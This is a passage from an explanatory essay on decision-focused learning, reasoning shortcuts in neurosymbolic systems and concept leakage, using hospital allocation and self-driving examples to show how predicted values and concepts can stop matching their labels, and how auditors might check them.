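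ℓ(ĉ, c) = cᵀw\*(ĉ) − cᵀw\*(c).

Here c is the list of true costs, ĉ is the prediction, and w\*(·) is the decision the solver returns for a given list. The first term is the true cost of the decision based on the predictions, and the second is the lowest achievable true cost. When the solver maximises, the two terms swap places. Adam Elmachtoub and Paul Grigas introduced this measure as the Smart Predict-then-Optimize (SPO) loss.

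In two-stage training, developers train the predictor to reduce prediction error, usually squared error, and connect the solver only afterwards. Decision-focused learning instead trains the predictor to reduce regret. Because yes-or-no decisions change in jumps, developers train on a smoother substitute for regret, such as SPO+.

Liu illustrates the benefit of decision-focused learning with a driver who can take a route that always costs 1 or a route whose cost depends on conditions, summarised by a number x. The ordinary best-fitting straight line puts the switch between routes at about x = 4 instead of near x = 1, so the driver chooses the worse route everywhere in between. A line that fits the data much less well puts the switch in the right place and gives nearly optimal decisions. The true relationship is not a straight line, so any straight-line model will have errors, and decision-focused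 learning moves them to where they do little harm.

Those harmless errors can be enormous. Suppose a buyer can take one of two items, whose true values are 10 and 12.

| Prediction | Squared error | Item chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| (11.5, 11) | 1.5² + 1² = 3.25 | First | 2 |
| (1, 50) | 9² + 38² = 1,525 | Second | 0 |

The second prediction, (1, 50), has zero regret, as does every other pair in which the second number is larger, including the true values, (10, 12). Training on regret alone therefore doesn't favour the true values over (1, 50). A reviewer can infer from the 50 that the model ranked the second item higher, but not that the item is worth about 50, that it is worth fifty times as much as the first, or that the choice was clear-cut.

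*Decision-Focused Learning: Foundations, State of the Art, Benchmark and Future Opportunities* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes the predictions as an intermediary step whose accuracy is not the primary focus of training. That approach is reasonable for a routing system. But the hospital's file would still label the numbers as years of life, and C's family would try to dispute them as if they were.

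Predictions used for many different decisions are more constrained. If the number of free beds changed from day to day, a good predictor would have to rank all the patients correctly, not just separate the top two from the rest. Even then, it could multiply every predicted gain by ten without changing any allocation.

Some methods don't need true values. *PyEPO* (Tang and Khalil, 2022), a software library for this kind of training, includes one called PFYL that learns from examples of optimal decisions. If a hospital used its own past allocations as the examples, the network would learn "gains" that make those allocations look optimal, as in inverse optimisation. Any bias in the doctors' past choices could then reappear in the file as a medical forecast.

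### What trained predictors do

The clearest evidence that this happens in practice comes from finance. In *Return Prediction for Mean-Variance Portfolio Selection*, Lee, Bae and Jeon (2024) trained networks to predict the next day's returns for companies in two American stock indices, using data from 2010 to 2024. A solver then chose the portfolio that maximised predicted return minus a penalty for risk. They compared networks trained on squared error, on regret, and on several mixtures of the two.

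When the network was trained on squared error, its prediction errors for individual shares fluctuated around zero. When it was trained on regret alone, it persistently overestimated the returns of shares the portfolio favoured and underestimated those of shares it left out. The gap between the two groups' errors widened as regret was given more weight in training. An investor who asked why the fund had rejected a company would see a forecast of very low returns, but the forecast would be that low partly because understating the returns had helped the solver to reject the company.

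The exaggeration also weakened the risk-aversion setting that people had written into the solver's objective. A higher value should spread the money over more shares. In tests that let one share take up the whole portfolio, the accuracy-trained models held 1.4 shares on average at the lowest setting and 4.0 at the highest, while the regret-trained models held exactly one at every setting. A reviewer who saw a high risk-aversion value in the objective would have expected a more diversified portfolio than the system chose.

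Lee and colleagues call the biases "features, not flaws" because they improved the portfolios. They attribute the biases to the way regret training weights each share's error by its relationship to the other shares. Their derivation covers a problem without constraints, where the training signal disappears once the predictions are exactly right. It therefore doesn't fully explain why the networks in their constrained experiments exaggerated so much. The pattern appeared in both indices and at every level of risk aversion.

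Tang and Khalil found a milder effect in shortest-path problems. SPO+ and PFYL made good decisions but had larger prediction errors than two-stage methods, mainly because their predictions were on a different scale. If a model doubles every cost, the best route stays the same, and a reviewer can still see which road is slower and by what proportion. The label would give the wrong units, which is easier to discover and correct than the kind of split Lee and colleagues observed.

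*Decision-Focused Learning via Tangent-Space Projection of Prediction Error* (2026) helps to explain why predicted costs can stop matching the quantities they are labelled as. It shows that the training signal for regret is the signal for squared error with the parts that don't affect the decision removed. Accuracy therefore doesn't conflict with good decisions, and a perfect prediction achieves both. But training on regret leaves errors in the removed parts uncorrected, and those parts can include the numbers a reviewer wants to check.

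### Is the loss of accuracy worth it?

Decision-focused learning improves decisions on some problems but not others. Mandi and colleagues compared eleven methods, including two-stage training, on seven problems, and no method was best on all of them. In one problem, a linear model had to predict travel costs on a small grid. Two-stage training had the lowest regret when the true relationship was linear, but nearly all the decision-focused methods beat it when the relationship was highly non-linear. In a portfolio problem with a risk limit, two-stage training did very well and beat four of the decision-focused methods.

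Benchmark results don't always agree. In one popular test, a network predicts the cost of crossing each square of a terrain map from the video game Warcraft, and a solver then finds the lowest-cost path. Mandi and colleagues found two-stage training significantly worse than every decision-focused method they tested, and the gap grew with map size. Tang and Khalil found it about as good as the leading methods on the same task, using the smallest map size. Details of training seem to matter a lot, so a vendor who claims that regret training is necessary should have to show it for the problem at hand.

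Liu explains that two-stage training should be enough for a linear problem with known constraints if it estimates the expected costs accurately, because the best decision depends only on those costs. If the model is flexible enough to represent the true relationship, two-stage training also tends to learn it from less data than regret training does, because regret discards much of the information in each example. The case for regret training is strongest when the model is too simple for the task. For a high-stakes system, it may be better to improve the model than to accept predicted costs that nobody can check.

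### Small changes in the inputs

A prediction that has drifted from the true value could also be more sensitive to small changes in the input. Farhat (2023), in *On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning*, tested this with ten decision-focused methods and a two-stage baseline on three problems: choosing half-hour slots in an electricity market, selecting a portfolio, and finding paths on the Warcraft maps. Farhat altered each input slightly, in the direction that would most increase either the prediction error or the regret.

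In the electricity problem, all the models made predictions far from the true values. Those that had started with the lowest regret held up best against the first attack and worst against the second, while those with the highest regret showed the opposite pattern. In the portfolio problem, predictions were close to the true values and neither attack did much harm. The models were also fairly robust on the Warcraft maps, where the attacks did most harm to the method with the largest prediction error. Farhat concluded that models which reach good decisions through inaccurate predictions tend to be more vulnerable.

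This is suggestive, but the study covers only three problems, and they differ in much more than prediction accuracy. Farhat ran only the first attack on the two-stage baseline, which has no decision loss to attack, so the study can't show that two-stage training is safer overall. Mandi and colleagues describe related work on poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. Those attacks worked on decision-focused models but took a lot of computation, and attacks designed for two-stage models also worked on decision-focused ones.

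Later work measures fragility more exactly. Spitzer and Sanson (2026), in *Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, use the stability radius, which is how far the costs can move before the decision changes. Zhang and colleagues measure how far a prediction lies from the edge of its optimality cone. An inaccurate prediction can be very stable by these measures. If the predicted costs are the true values, 10 and 12, a change of just over 2 in one of them reverses the choice. If the prediction is (1, 50), the choice stays the same even when one number changes by almost 49.

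But the attacks alter the patient's record or the map, not the costs directly. If a network multiplies all its outputs by ten, the stability radius grows tenfold, but so does the effect of any change in the record, so the decision is no safer. Fragility therefore depends on both the stability radius and how much the network's outputs change when its input changes. Farhat's hypothesis relies on the outputs' distance from the true values, which is at best a rough guide to either.

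An auditor can sensibly use the margin from two-stage predictions to decide which cases need a second look, because a patient who missed a bed by a tenth of a year deserves more attention than one who missed it by five years. But when the predictions are regret-trained, the margin may be an artefact of training. The split that Lee and colleagues found would make doubtful cases look clear-cut.

### Does decision-focused learning aid interpretability?

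In *Generalized Decision Focused Learning under Imprecise Uncertainty*, Shariatmadar, Yorke-Smith and colleagues (2025) argue that decision-focused learning "facilitates the interpretability of the decision-making process". They reason that aligning the predictor with the optimisation problem helps stakeholders understand how predictions influence decisions, which matters in healthcare and finance. They do not test this claim.

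In Liu's route example, the decision-focused line shows a driver the right place to switch routes, while the better-fitting line shows the wrong one. Someone who studied the decision-focused model would learn when each route is better. Training on regret also rewards a predictor less for responding to features that never affect a decision, so an explanation of its output might concentrate on the features that do.

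However, people can trace how predictions influence decisions just as easily after two-stage training, because the solver is the same. The training method does change how much they can learn from the predictions. A family asking whether C would really gain only 3 years needs the 3 to be an estimate of something. If it is only a score that puts C below the cut-off, it should honestly be called an allocation score, and the reviewer has to investigate how the network arrived at it. So the claim holds for the points at which a decision switches, but the evidence from portfolios goes against it for individual numbers.

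### Ways to keep the numbers meaningful

The simplest remedy is two-stage training. It trains the network directly to make each number match its label, and a reviewer can test the predictor without the solver. It is also much faster. On a scheduling problem, Mandi and colleagues found that several decision-focused methods took almost 100 times as long per pass through the data, because they had to call the solver for every example. But two-stage training leads to worse decisions when the model is too simple. Tang and Khalil improved its decisions by letting software choose and tune the predictor, but SPO+ still did better. Two-stage training also can't repair bad data. If past records understate how much some patients benefit from a bed, an accurate model of those records will too.

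A compromise is to train on regret while penalising predictions for departing from the true values, which often increases regret only slightly. Tang and Khalil brought the squared error of the decision-focused methods down to about that of two-stage linear regression, with only a minor effect on regret for SPO+ and PFYL. In the portfolio tests, mixtures of regret and squared error gave the best return for the risk taken in six of the eight combinations of index and risk aversion. Regret alone was best in the other two, and squared error alone was never best.

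The penalty can also make errors fall more evenly on different groups. In one resource-allocation test in *End-to-End Fairness Optimization with Fair Decision-Focused Learning* (2026), training on regret alone gave the lowest regret but the least accurate predictions and the largest disparity between groups, at 71.0. Adding an accuracy term reduced the disparity to 27.3, and adding a fairness term instead reduced it to 27.2 without making the decisions worse. With several resources to allocate, the accuracy term reduced the disparity only from 0.176 to 0.150, while the fairness term reduced it to 0.102, so an accurate predictor can still mislead reviewers more about one group than about another.

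A developer still has to choose the size of the penalty, and a small one leaves some of the bias in place. The penalty also requires true values for the training cases, so it can't be used when the only data are past decisions. Reviewers should also check what a penalty is for. Spitzer and Sanson recommend a different kind, called cost regularisation, which controls the scale of the predicted costs. Many training methods add noise to these costs. If the costs are too large, the noise has no effect and the network learns nothing. If they are too small, the noise alone determines the decision. Controlling the scale makes training more reliable, but it doesn't bring the predicted costs closer to their true values.

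Another remedy is to look at which training cases led to a decision. An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. Zhang and colleagues extend this to the solver's decision by calculating how the example shifts the model's weights, how that changes the predicted costs, and how those costs affect the margin between the chosen solution and a neighbouring one. In the hospital, such a tool might show that records from one ward had pushed C's prediction below B's, and an investigator could then examine those records.

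Zhang and colleagues designed the method to handle corrupted data, not to explain decisions. They use the influence scores to give harmful examples less weight and then retrain the predictor, which reduced regret on random linear problems and shortest-path problems. The method needs a small set of examples known to be correct, which may be hard to get in medicine. It also relies on an approximation for small changes and on assumptions that suit linear regression better than deep networks. It can identify the records that influenced a number without showing whether the number measures the quantity it is labeled as.

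The most direct test of a label is to compare the predictions with what later happens. In *Online Decision-Focused Learning*, Capitaine, Haddouche and colleagues (2025) study a system that makes a decision, then observes the true cost of every option, including the ones it rejected, and updates its predictor. The updates aim at better decisions, so they don't by themselves make the predictions accurate, but an auditor could use the same feedback to measure the errors. A fund's auditor can do this easily, because the returns of shares the fund didn't buy are public. This check would expose the split that Lee and colleagues found.

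A hospital's auditor has much less evidence. If C doesn't get a bed, nobody finds out how long C would have lived with one. A's "6" is supposed to measure the difference between A's outcomes with and without a bed, but the hospital sees only the outcome with one, and may wait years to see it. The auditor can compare groups of similar patients who did and didn't get beds, or use a clinical trial if one exists. With either method, the auditor can check whether the predictions are right on average, but not whether C's 3 should have been a 5.

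## Symbols that do not mean what their names say

Developers usually train concept networks only on the final answers, so nobody checks during training whether a concept such as "pedestrian present" matches the picture. Anyone could make that comparison, which makes the concept look easier to check than a predicted gain in years of life. Without that check, the solver's inputs match their labels only if the network happens to attach each name to the right thing.

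In computer science, symbol grounding is the problem of linking a symbol in a formal system to the thing in the world that its name refers to. A solver treats the word "pedestrian" in a rule as a variable and would reach the same decisions if the variable were named x₂, so writing the word does not ground it.

In a reasoning shortcut, the meanings are wrong but the final answers in training are right, so the network has no wrong answer to learn from. With an ordinary prediction error, it does. If a network misses a pedestrian in fog and the car goes when it should have stopped, training registers a mistake, and more foggy pictures will probably help. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) defines shortcuts as the wrong assignments that better training and more examples do not remove.

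### A car that stops for the wrong reason

Under the earlier driving rule, a car must stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Suppose the network reports "red light" whenever it sees either one, and never reports "pedestrian". Somebody later reuses the network in an ambulance, which may proceed in an emergency as long as the network reports no pedestrian.

| On the road | Network's report | Decision, ordinary rule | Decision, emergency rule | Correct in an emergency |
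|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Go | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go | Stop |

Every decision is right under the ordinary rule. The only sign of trouble is that the log gives a red light as the reason for stopping on a road that may have no traffic lights. Under the emergency rule, the ambulance drives at the pedestrian, even though the new rule is correct and the solver applied it correctly. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) still uses this case to illustrate an open problem.

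The shortcut also misleads anyone looking for the basis of a decision. When the car stopped for the pedestrian, removing the pedestrian would have changed the decision, but the log records a red light that was never there.

A formal proof can miss the fault too. Suppose an auditor uses a verification tool to prove that the ambulance always stops when the concept "pedestrian" is true. The proof succeeds because the network never reports a pedestrian. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) treats such trivial compliance as a separate failure, in which a network satisfies a rule without learning the concept behind it.

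A shortcut isn't always harmful. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that if people only want accurate decisions that obey the rules, a system with a shortcut can be as good as a correct one. This holds only while the rules and the conditions on the road stay the same. People who want solver layers for oversight usually want the explanation as well.

### Why right answers do not fix the meanings

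Suppose a laboratory repeats a blood test whenever two test strips disagree. If 1 stands for a positive strip and 0 for a negative one, this rule is the logical operation XOR, which gives 1 when its two inputs differ and 0 when they match. Now suppose a network reads every positive strip as negative and vice versa. It turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), which still differ, and (1, 1) into (0, 0), which still match. The laboratory therefore repeats the right tests even though every strip reading in its files is wrong.

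Marconato and colleagues' 2023 paper gives a way to count such shortcuts. Let g be the true concept values in a case, α(g) the values the network reports, and β the rule that turns concept values into an answer. A mapping α fits the training data perfectly if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the data.

The correct mapping, α(g) = g, always passes this test. Every other mapping that passes is a shortcut.

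For the strips, there are four possible pairs of readings, and 4⁴ = 256 ways to map true pairs to reported ones. The pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) both give the answer 0, so a network can report each as itself or as the other without changing the answer. The same is true of (0, 1) and (1, 0), which both give the answer 1. Each of the four true pairs can therefore be reported in two ways, so 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 mappings give perfect answers, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

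For the car, one combination of pedestrian and red light means "go" and three mean "stop". A network can report each "stop" combination as any of the three and still answer correctly, so 3³ = 27 mappings fit the training answers and 26 of them are shortcuts. Adding a third concept, "green light", that the rule doesn't use raises the number of fitting mappings to 2² × 6⁶ = 186,624. A network won't find them all equally easy to learn, but the training answers don't distinguish the correct mapping from the others.

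The reason lies in the training loss, which for each image is −log p, where p is the probability that the system gives to the right final answer. When a pedestrian is in the road, a correct network reports "pedestrian" with probability 1, so "stop" has probability 1 and the loss is zero. The shortcut network reports "red light" with probability 1, which also gives "stop" probability 1, so its loss is zero too. Shortcuts are therefore unintended optima, with no lower loss for training to reach. Testing on new images of the same kind doesn't reveal them either, because accuracy there depends on the same final answers. Marconato and colleagues also describe a 2024 theorem showing that, for flexible networks whose rules allow several concept combinations to produce the same answer, the error in the answers can be zero while the error in the concepts grows without limit.

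The rule is one of four things that determine how many shortcuts a task has. If the rule is y = 2C₁ + C₂, where C₁ and C₂ are yes-or-no concepts, the four combinations give four different answers, so no shortcut is possible. The rule "C₁ or C₂" allows shortcuts because three of the four combinations give the same answer.

The training data also matter. Suppose a network learns to read handwritten digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read the 4 as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4, and both sums would still be correct. Adding the examples 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 rules this out. The first forces the network to read the 5 correctly, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits. But more data doesn't always help. The XOR shortcuts remain possible even when the training set contains every combination.

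The other two factors are the training objective, which can include more than the final answer, and the network's design. If the network has to read each test strip without seeing the other, only one of the 15 XOR shortcuts remains, the one that flips both strips.

### Evidence from trained networks

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested whether networks actually learn the shortcuts available to them, using three neurosymbolic designs. In one task, the systems had to say whether the number of 1s among three bits was odd, and the training set contained every combination. The researchers trained each design repeatedly until they had 30 runs with nearly perfect answers. All 30 runs of each design had learned a shortcut. In a second task, adding two handwritten digits, between 82.9% and 100% of the runs learned one. When the researchers made the networks read each bit or digit separately,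 no run learned a shortcut in either task.

Reading the digits separately was not enough for the networks to identify them correctly when the data were incomplete. In another test, the networks saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The test used the F1 score, which runs here from 0 to 100 and falls when a network misses something that is there or reports something that isn't. The three designs scored 85.1, 99.3 and 98.1 on the sums but only 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on the digits themselves, so they had learned to add while misreading almost every digit.

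The same paper includes a test on BDD-OIA, a set of frames from real driving with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. The test used DeepProbLog, whose design guarantees that its answers comply with the written rules.

| Training method | F1 for actions | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, plus a term that spreads out the concept predictions | 72.1 | 48.1 |
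| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and the spreading term | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concept labels only, with the network then frozen | 64.8 | 60.3 |

The score of 39.4 reflects both shortcuts and ordinary mistakes, because some concepts are hard to see in a dashcam frame. The network in the last row, which learned the concepts from labels, reached only about 60, so the 20-point gap is a better guide to the harm done by training on actions alone. For some actions, the network trained without concept labels reported the same combination of concepts whatever the scene contained, so a reviewer would have read the same reason every time.

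In DeepProbLog, improving the concepts lowered the action score by about three points. Another system, which combined its concepts in a learned linear layer and added some unnamed ones, scored 70.8 on actions and 62.1 on concepts. The trade-off may therefore be avoidable, but a reviewer can't tell what the unnamed concepts represent. Even the best of these systems got its concepts wrong too often for a reviewer to treat its log as a record of what was on the road.

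*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) presents rsbench, a benchmark of eight tasks. Some are arithmetic, some are logic puzzles about shapes and colours, and two are driving tasks, BDD-OIA and a version with computer-generated scenes. The computer-generated version lets researchers test a network on situations that its training data left out, such as emergencies. In rsbench, the driving tasks have 20 concepts and four actions, which gives about a million combinations of concepts, some of which the rules exclude, and at most 16 combinations of actions. The rules are so ambiguous that shortcuts would exist even if the training set covered every possible case. Bortolotti and colleagues tested both ordinary and neurosymbolic networks and concluded that getting good concepts from either is "a far-from-solved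 problem".

Most of this evidence comes from benchmarks, and researchers chose several of them because they allow shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues say it is difficult to gauge how common shortcuts are in real applications. But the conditions that produce them are ordinary. The system has many concepts, few possible decisions, and labels only for the decisions.

### Checking for shortcuts

An auditor can look for shortcuts before anyone trains a network, because their number depends only on the rule, the concept combinations in the data and the assumptions about the network. The rsbench tool countrss represents each possible mapping as a grid of zeros and ones, writes the conditions for perfect answers as a logical formula, and estimates how many grids satisfy it. It assumes the network's design keeps the concepts separate, since the formula would otherwise become far too large.

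A count of zero is valuable because of a theorem that Marconato and colleagues describe for systems that combine concepts by probabilistic logic, as DeepProbLog does. If the image always determines the concepts, the concepts always determine the answer, and no mapping of the kind counted above is a shortcut, then a system that fits the answers perfectly must have the right concepts.

Proving that a task has no shortcuts can be hard, however. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) shows that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Finding the smallest set of changes that would remove all shortcuts is also hard. Checking whether any two concept values can be swapped without changing the answers is quick, but it can miss shortcuts. In one of the paper's examples, no two values can be swapped, but several can rotate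 among themselves without changing the answers. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) builds on this work by grouping shortcuts that differ only by a symmetry of the rules, so that an evaluator can treat them as one failure.

After training, the best check is to have people label the concepts in a sample of images and compare their labels with the network's. An auditor should need far fewer labels for this than a developer needs for training. The sample has to include cases that separate the concepts, such as pedestrians on roads without traffic lights. An auditor with no labels can train several networks and see whether their concepts agree. Disagreement shows that the training answers did not determine what the concepts mean, but agreement is weaker evidence because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

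### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts and train on those labels too. Labels for every combination of concepts would remove all shortcuts, but the number of combinations doubles with each added yes-or-no concept. With fewer labels, a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still use a shortcut on the others. In Marconato and colleagues' 2023 test with even and odd digits, adding concept labels left two of the three designs with digit scores below 1. Combining the labels with the spreading term raised those two to 88.0 and 98.6, but the third reached only 41.5.

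Missing or noisy labels also limit the result. In the driving data, many frames lacked labels for the concepts that would justify a left turn, and training on those frames didn't fix the concepts. A large vision model could supply labels more cheaply than people. Marconato and colleagues warn that such labels can be noisy, citing tests from 2025 in which models misjudged basic visual concepts. Newer models may do better, and a developer can measure their error rate on a small sample labelled by people.

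A version that needs less labelling uses prototypes, which are a few labelled examples of each concept. The network assigns a concept to an image according to how closely the image resembles the prototypes. In theory this can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling, if images of the same concept form a distinct cluster in the network's internal representation.

Another remedy is to train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. For the car, this could be the emergency rule, with training data that also show whether an ambulance should proceed in each kind of scene. A clear road gives "go" under both rules, and a red light alone gives "stop" under one and "go" under the other, so the network has to report both scenes correctly. Only the two combinations with a pedestrian still have the same labels, because both give "stop" under both rules. That leaves 2² = 4 mappings that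 fit the data, one of which is correct, so the number of shortcuts falls from 26 to 3. All three are wrong only about whether there is also a red light when a pedestrian is in the road.

The experiments support this remedy, though only on digits. Networks that learned to add three particular pairs of digits had a digit score of about zero. Networks that learned to multiply them scored between 37.6 and 78.1, and those that learned both scored at least 98.3. Developers need final answers for the second task but no concept labels. They also need to choose the task well, because pairing addition with asking which digit is larger would still allow some shortcuts in the earlier example with 4 + 5 and 3 + 2.

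A developer could also change the rules, which needs no labels, for example by adding that a traffic light is never red and green at once. If the network reports green lights correctly, it can then no longer report "red light" for a pedestrian who crosses in front of a green one. The opposite mistake, reporting "pedestrian" for a red light, would still satisfy every rule. An ambulance with that fault would stop at red lights in an emergency, which is the safer error. Changing the rules takes expertise, and Marconato and colleagues list no experiments that test it. It also doesn't suit every task, since adding a constraint to the rules of addition would change what addition means.

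A reconstruction penalty trains the network to redraw the input from its concepts, with help from some extra variables for style. A network that outputs 1 for both a 2 and a 3 can't redraw them properly, so the penalty discourages merging them. It doesn't prevent a swap, because a network that labels every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2 still has the information needed to redraw both. In the test with even and odd digits, reconstruction alone left the digit scores at 0.1 or lower. Redrawing a street scene is much harder than redrawing a digit, and may require outlines of each object.

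| Remedy | Extra labels | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Many, for each concept | Large gains on driving data, but concept scores stayed near 60 |
| Prototypes | A few per concept | Worked on digits and simple shapes, not on driving data |
| A second task | Final answers for that task | Nearly perfect concepts on digits; untested on driving data |
| Changed rules | None | Untested |
| Reconstruction | None | Failed alone on even and odd digits; untested on driving data |
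| Separate reading of each object | None, but may need object outlines | Removed all shortcuts in two tasks with complete data |
| Ensembles | None | Identify doubtful concepts without correcting them |

Marconato and colleagues' overview lists four remedies that researchers have tried on BDD-OIA, including concept labels and prototypes, but none prevented all shortcuts there. One newer proposal, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026), makes some combinations of concepts more probable than others during training, based on general knowledge about how concepts relate, and needs only the final answers as labels.

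Another approach uses ensembles to warn people about shortcuts that remain. A single network is usually very confident, even about concepts it gets wrong, and training encourages this. Suppose it gave "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each when a pedestrian was in the road. Most systems treat the two as independent, so the chance that neither is present would be 0.25, and the probability of "stop" would be 0.75. Training penalises that, which pushes the network to be certain of at least one of the two concepts, whether or not it is the right one.

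A method called bears trains several networks, rewards them for finding different concept assignments, and averages their predictions. One network might label pedestrians as red lights while another does the opposite, so the averaged prediction has low confidence for both. If all the networks agree on green lights, confidence for those stays high. Five to ten networks are usually enough. Marconato and colleagues describe experiments in which the method made systems markedly better at showing which concepts were unreliable. Developers can then spend their labelling budget on those concepts.

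This may be the most useful of the easier remedies for a reviewer, because a log that marks "red light" as doubtful is less misleading than one that reports it with 99% confidence. But the system still can't determine whether the input showed a pedestrian, and a confident report may only mean that all the networks made the same mistake.

### When the network learns the rules too

In the systems described so far, people wrote the rules and the network learned only the concepts. Some systems learn both, and the best-known example is SATNet, which Zico Kolter, one of the two researchers behind OptNet, and his colleagues presented in 2019. The layer solves MAXSAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy as many clauses in a list as possible. A clause might be "cell 1 is not a 5 or cell 2 is not a 5". SATNet smooths this problem for training and learns the clauses from examples.

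The inventors trained SATNet on 9,000 ordinary 9 × 9 Sudoku puzzles without giving it the rules, and it solved 98.3% of 1,000 new ones. In a harder version, the given digits were pictures of handwriting, which a separate network read for SATNet. The combined system solved 63.2% of these puzzles. The inventors estimated that the best possible result was about 74.8%, because the reading network was right on 99.2% of digits and puzzles had 36.2 given digits on average. A leading machine learning conference gave the paper an honourable mention for its best paper award. The system appeared to have learned what the digits were and how Sudoku works at the same time, with almost no help.

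*Assessing SATNet's Ability to Solve the Symbol Grounding Problem* (Chang, Flokas and colleagues, 2023; first presented in 2020) found that SATNet's training had leaked the labels of the pictured digits. The training code compared all 81 cells of the output with the solved puzzle, including the cells given at the start. Because SATNet passes the given cells through unchanged, errors in those cells trained the reading network directly on which digit each picture showed. When Chang and colleagues removed the leaked labels, the system solved 0% of the puzzles, even the ones it had trained on, and the reading network did no better than chance. The version without pictures worked as well as before.

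They also repeated the original experiment, including the leaked labels, with ten different random starting points. Eight of the ten runs failed completely. In the two that worked, the system began to solve puzzles only after the reading network had learned the digits from the leaked labels.

*Techniques for Symbol Grounding with SATNet* (Topan, Rolnick and Si, 2021) traced the eight failures to how the software calculated its training signals, and a small correction made the runs stable. The corrected system solved 66.5% of puzzles when it had labels for the given cells, but still 0% without them. The software fault therefore explains the unreliable runs but not the failure to ground the digits.

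SATNet's failure was easier to detect than a reasoning shortcut because its answers were wrong once the leaked labels were removed. Until then, its score of 63.2% had looked like evidence that the system had grounded its own symbols. Chang and colleagues needed access to the training code to discover that it had not, and an auditor with only the finished system could not have told where its ability to recognize the digits came from.

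Topan and colleagues then found a way to train the system without labels for the given cells. They first had a program sort the pictures into nine groups by appearance, and trained the reading network on those groups. They then trained SATNet with a loss function designed to find the best match between the nine groups and the nine digits in the answers. The match had to come from the labelled answers in the empty cells. Sudoku's rules alone can't provide it, because swapping all the 5s and 7s in a valid puzzle gives another valid puzzle. Once the match was clear, they fixed it and trained the whole system as usual. It solved 64.8% of the puzzles.

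The method works only if the initial sorting is at least about 88% accurate, and the sorting program fell short in four runs out of ten. The method also depends on knowing how many symbols there are and on each symbol looking distinct. Handwritten digits meet both conditions much better than the contents of a street scene do.

Learning the rules also creates a new kind of failure, in which the concepts, the rule or both are wrong but together give the right answers in training. *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) calls this a joint reasoning shortcut. In its example, a system has to say whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd. It is trained only on even digits followed by even, odd by odd, and odd by even. The system can learn to label odd digits 1 and even digits 0, then subtract the second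 label from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but it gives −1 for an even digit followed by an odd one, where the correct answer is 1.

A reviewer would find this system very readable because it has two simple concepts and a single subtraction, but it is simpler than the correct rule. Bortolotti and colleagues found in experiments that learned rules were often much simpler than the correct ones, which led to errors on unfamiliar cases. Simplicity makes a rule easier to check, but here it can also be a sign that the system learned only as much as the training data required.

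Joint shortcuts can greatly outnumber ordinary ones. When a system learns its own concepts, they have no names until people match them to labelled examples, so Bortolotti and colleagues don't count renaming as an error if the rule compensates for it. Even with that allowance, their formula gives 160 joint shortcuts for the two test strips, compared with 15 when people write the rule. Renaming can't recover two real concepts that the system has merged into one.

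Remedies that work for fixed rules often failed in these experiments. Concept labels helped, but a model trained with them could learn accurate concepts and still learn a wrong rule. A reviewer therefore has to test the rule separately, on combinations of concepts absent from the training data.

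## Concepts that carry more information than their names

Suppose a developer has labelled every concept, and a check on new images confirms that the network reports "pedestrian" exactly when there is one. The reported value can still carry other information if it is a score instead of a yes or no. The network might output 0.93 for pedestrians in daylight and 0.97 at night. Both count as a correct "yes", but a later module could use the difference to make decisions that depend on the time of day. Leakage is information that a concept's value carries beyond what its name describes.

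### Concept bottleneck models

Researchers have studied leakage mainly in concept bottleneck models, which developers train on concept labels as well as final answers. The first part of the model predicts a list of concepts from the input, and the second part, called the head, predicts the final answer from those concepts alone. The head is usually a linear formula or a small neural network. A system that feeds concepts to a solver layer has the same structure, with the solver as the head.

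The design should let a person trace each answer to named concepts and correct any that are wrong. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how this can fail. A model recommends cancer treatment from biopsy data, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not one of the concepts. During training, the model can learn to encode information about spread in its concept scores. A doctor who corrects the tumour grade may then also change this hidden information, and the recommendation could shift for reasons unrelated to grade.

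How much information can leak depends on the form of the concept values. Hard concepts are 0 or 1. Soft concepts are probabilities between 0 and 1, and some models use logits, which are scores with no upper or lower limit. A list of k hard concepts has 2ᵏ possible combinations, so it can pass at most k bits to the head. A single soft concept written to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values, so it can carry almost 10 bits, nearly as much as ten hard concepts, and computers store many more than three decimals. These are upper limits, and a real network may use very little of this capacity.

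Training also matters. Developers can train the two parts independently, each on true concept values, or train the concept network first and then train the head on its outputs. In joint training, both parts learn at once by minimising

λ × (concept error) + (error in the final answer).

When λ is small, training does little to keep the concept network's scores close to 0 and 1 if other values would help the head.

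### Two forms of leakage

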